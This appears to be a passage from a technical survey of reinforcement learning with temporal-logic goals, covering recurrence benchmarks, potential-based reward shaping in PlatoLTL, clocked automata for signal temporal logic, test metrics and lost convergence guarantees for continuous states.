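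Because endless goals have no success rate, Jackermeier and colleagues counted how often an agent completed an accepting cycle in 1,000 steps. LTL2Action can't learn such goals because it gives a positive reward only when a formula is complete. StructLTL had the highest average on 16 of the 18 goals, though the margins of error often overlapped.

On seven of these goals the counts were low, between 2.8 and 15.9 for StructLTL and between 2.1 and 13.8 for DeepLTL. On the other eleven they ranged from 351 to 881 for StructLTL and from 219 to 823 for DeepLTL. Such high counts suggest that on these goals, as with persistence, an agent is in an accepting state at every step once it settles. The seven goals with low counts better test whether an agent can return repeatedly, and on those even StructLTL usually completed only three or four rounds.

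Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *PlatoLTL*, extend this approach to more realistic robots. Their goals contain facts with numbers in them, such as "the first drone is at position (x, y, z)". Instead of learning each position separately, a small network converts the numbers into a representation of the subgoal. The agent also receives a bonus at each step,

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is higher the closer the robot is to its subgoal and the further it is from what it should avoid. The discounted bonuses cancel out over an episode, leaving −Φ of the starting state, provided that Φ is set to 0 at the end. This total is the same for every policy, so the bonus guides exploration without changing which policy is best.

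A badly chosen Φ can still give poor guidance. Suppose a robot arm has to grasp a cube and hold it at a target position. Rewarding progress on whichever of these two conditions is further from being met draws the gripper to a point between the cube and the target. Cloete and colleagues therefore reward progress towards grasping the cube first, and progress towards the target only after that.

On finite tasks, the bonus raised the arm's success rates from near zero to between 76 and 97 percent. With two drones, the rates were between 84 and 96 percent. A four-legged robot and an agent on a grid did about as well without the bonus as with it. These rates are for completing a task once. An arm that completed each round of an endless task with probability 0.97, and could not recover from a failure, would have about a 0.05 probability of completing 100 rounds.

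### Deadlines in real time

Signal temporal logic extends temporal logic to numerical measurements and real time. For example, it can require a cart to return within 30 seconds whenever it leaves the centre of its track. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates such requirements into automata with clocks and a Büchi condition. If the automaton allows alternatives, the agent chooses one. The automaton splits into copies when several requirements must hold together, and every copy must accept.

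In accepting states the reward is r and the discount is 1 − r, while elsewhere they are 0 and 1 − r². At r = 0.01, for example, the discounts are 0.99 and 0.9999. This is a case of the two-discount scheme in which the ratio that must approach 0 is r² / r = r, so the designer only has to choose r.

The copies share a total weight of 1, and the agent's reward is r times the weight in accepting states. If the return reaches its maximum of 1, the policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1. Lower returns are harder to interpret because a bad choice between alternatives can make the return too low, while sharing the weight can make it too high. For example, if one of two equally weighted copies fails permanently while the other keeps accepting, the agent earns half the full reward on every step even though it has violated the requirement.

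The experiments used a cart-pole and four simulated robot arms and hands. The agent had to move to one side and then to the other without leaving a safe range. In a harder version, it also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. Within 400,000 training steps, the method reached satisfaction rates at or near 1 on the harder version. Networks that received the last 5, 50 or 500 measurements instead of an automaton, and a network with its own learned memory, did much worse on that version.

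These results support the use of automata with clocks as memory. They don't test the reward scheme for recurrence, because the researchers set both discounts to 0.99 and none of the formulas contained a GF goal.

### Measuring recurrence in a finite test

In a small finite environment, a model checker can compute a learned policy's satisfaction probability exactly by combining the policy with the true transition probabilities and examining where the resulting process can settle. Hahn et al. and Kazemi et al. checked their tables of values this way. Continuous states cannot be listed and examined, so researchers count accepting visits in a fixed number of steps (1,000 for StructLTL and 2,000 for PlatoLTL).

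This count measures frequency, so, like average reward, it ranks the gamble above the steady policy. It also doesn't show how many runs succeeded. For example, StructLTL's average of 646 visits on one goal could mean that every run settled after about 350 steps, or that about 65 percent of runs settled at once and the rest failed.

A better measure would be the proportion of runs that still reach accepting states late in the test, which is 1 for the steady policy and 0.5 for the gamble. Even if 512 test runs of 1,000 steps all succeeded, the chance of failure per run could be as high as 0.58 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an agent would have less than a 0.3 percent chance of running for a million steps without failing.

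### Guarantees that no longer hold

Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that their method finds a policy with the highest satisfaction probability when the environment has finitely many states. For continuous states, they give experimental results instead of a proof, and note that such guarantees aren't possible in general. Several of the earlier proofs also fail for continuous states, for different reasons.

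The thresholds for ζ and γ exist because a finite product has finitely many positional policies, so there is a smallest gap between the best policies and the rest. With continuous actions there may be no gap, or even no best policy. For example, if an agent must choose a number x greater than 0 and then succeeds forever with probability 1 − x, it can always do better by choosing a smaller x. Shah and colleagues have to assume a gap to prove that a large enough λ makes the agent put the goal first. They point out that without a gap, the agent may sacrifice its ordinary reward to keep improving on the goal.

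The theory of good-for-MDPs automata also covers only finite environments. With infinitely many states, there may be no moment when a jump is certain to succeed, as in the process in which b's became rarer and rarer.

A neural network can assign a positive value to a rejecting component, such as the cellar, whose value would stay at 0 in a table initialized to 0. The network uses the same weights to estimate the values of many states, so a reward earned near the cellar can also raise the cellar's estimate. Where eventual discounting applies no discount between accepting visits, the cellar's Bellman equation is V = V. Any value satisfies this equation, so updates in the cellar don't lower the estimate.
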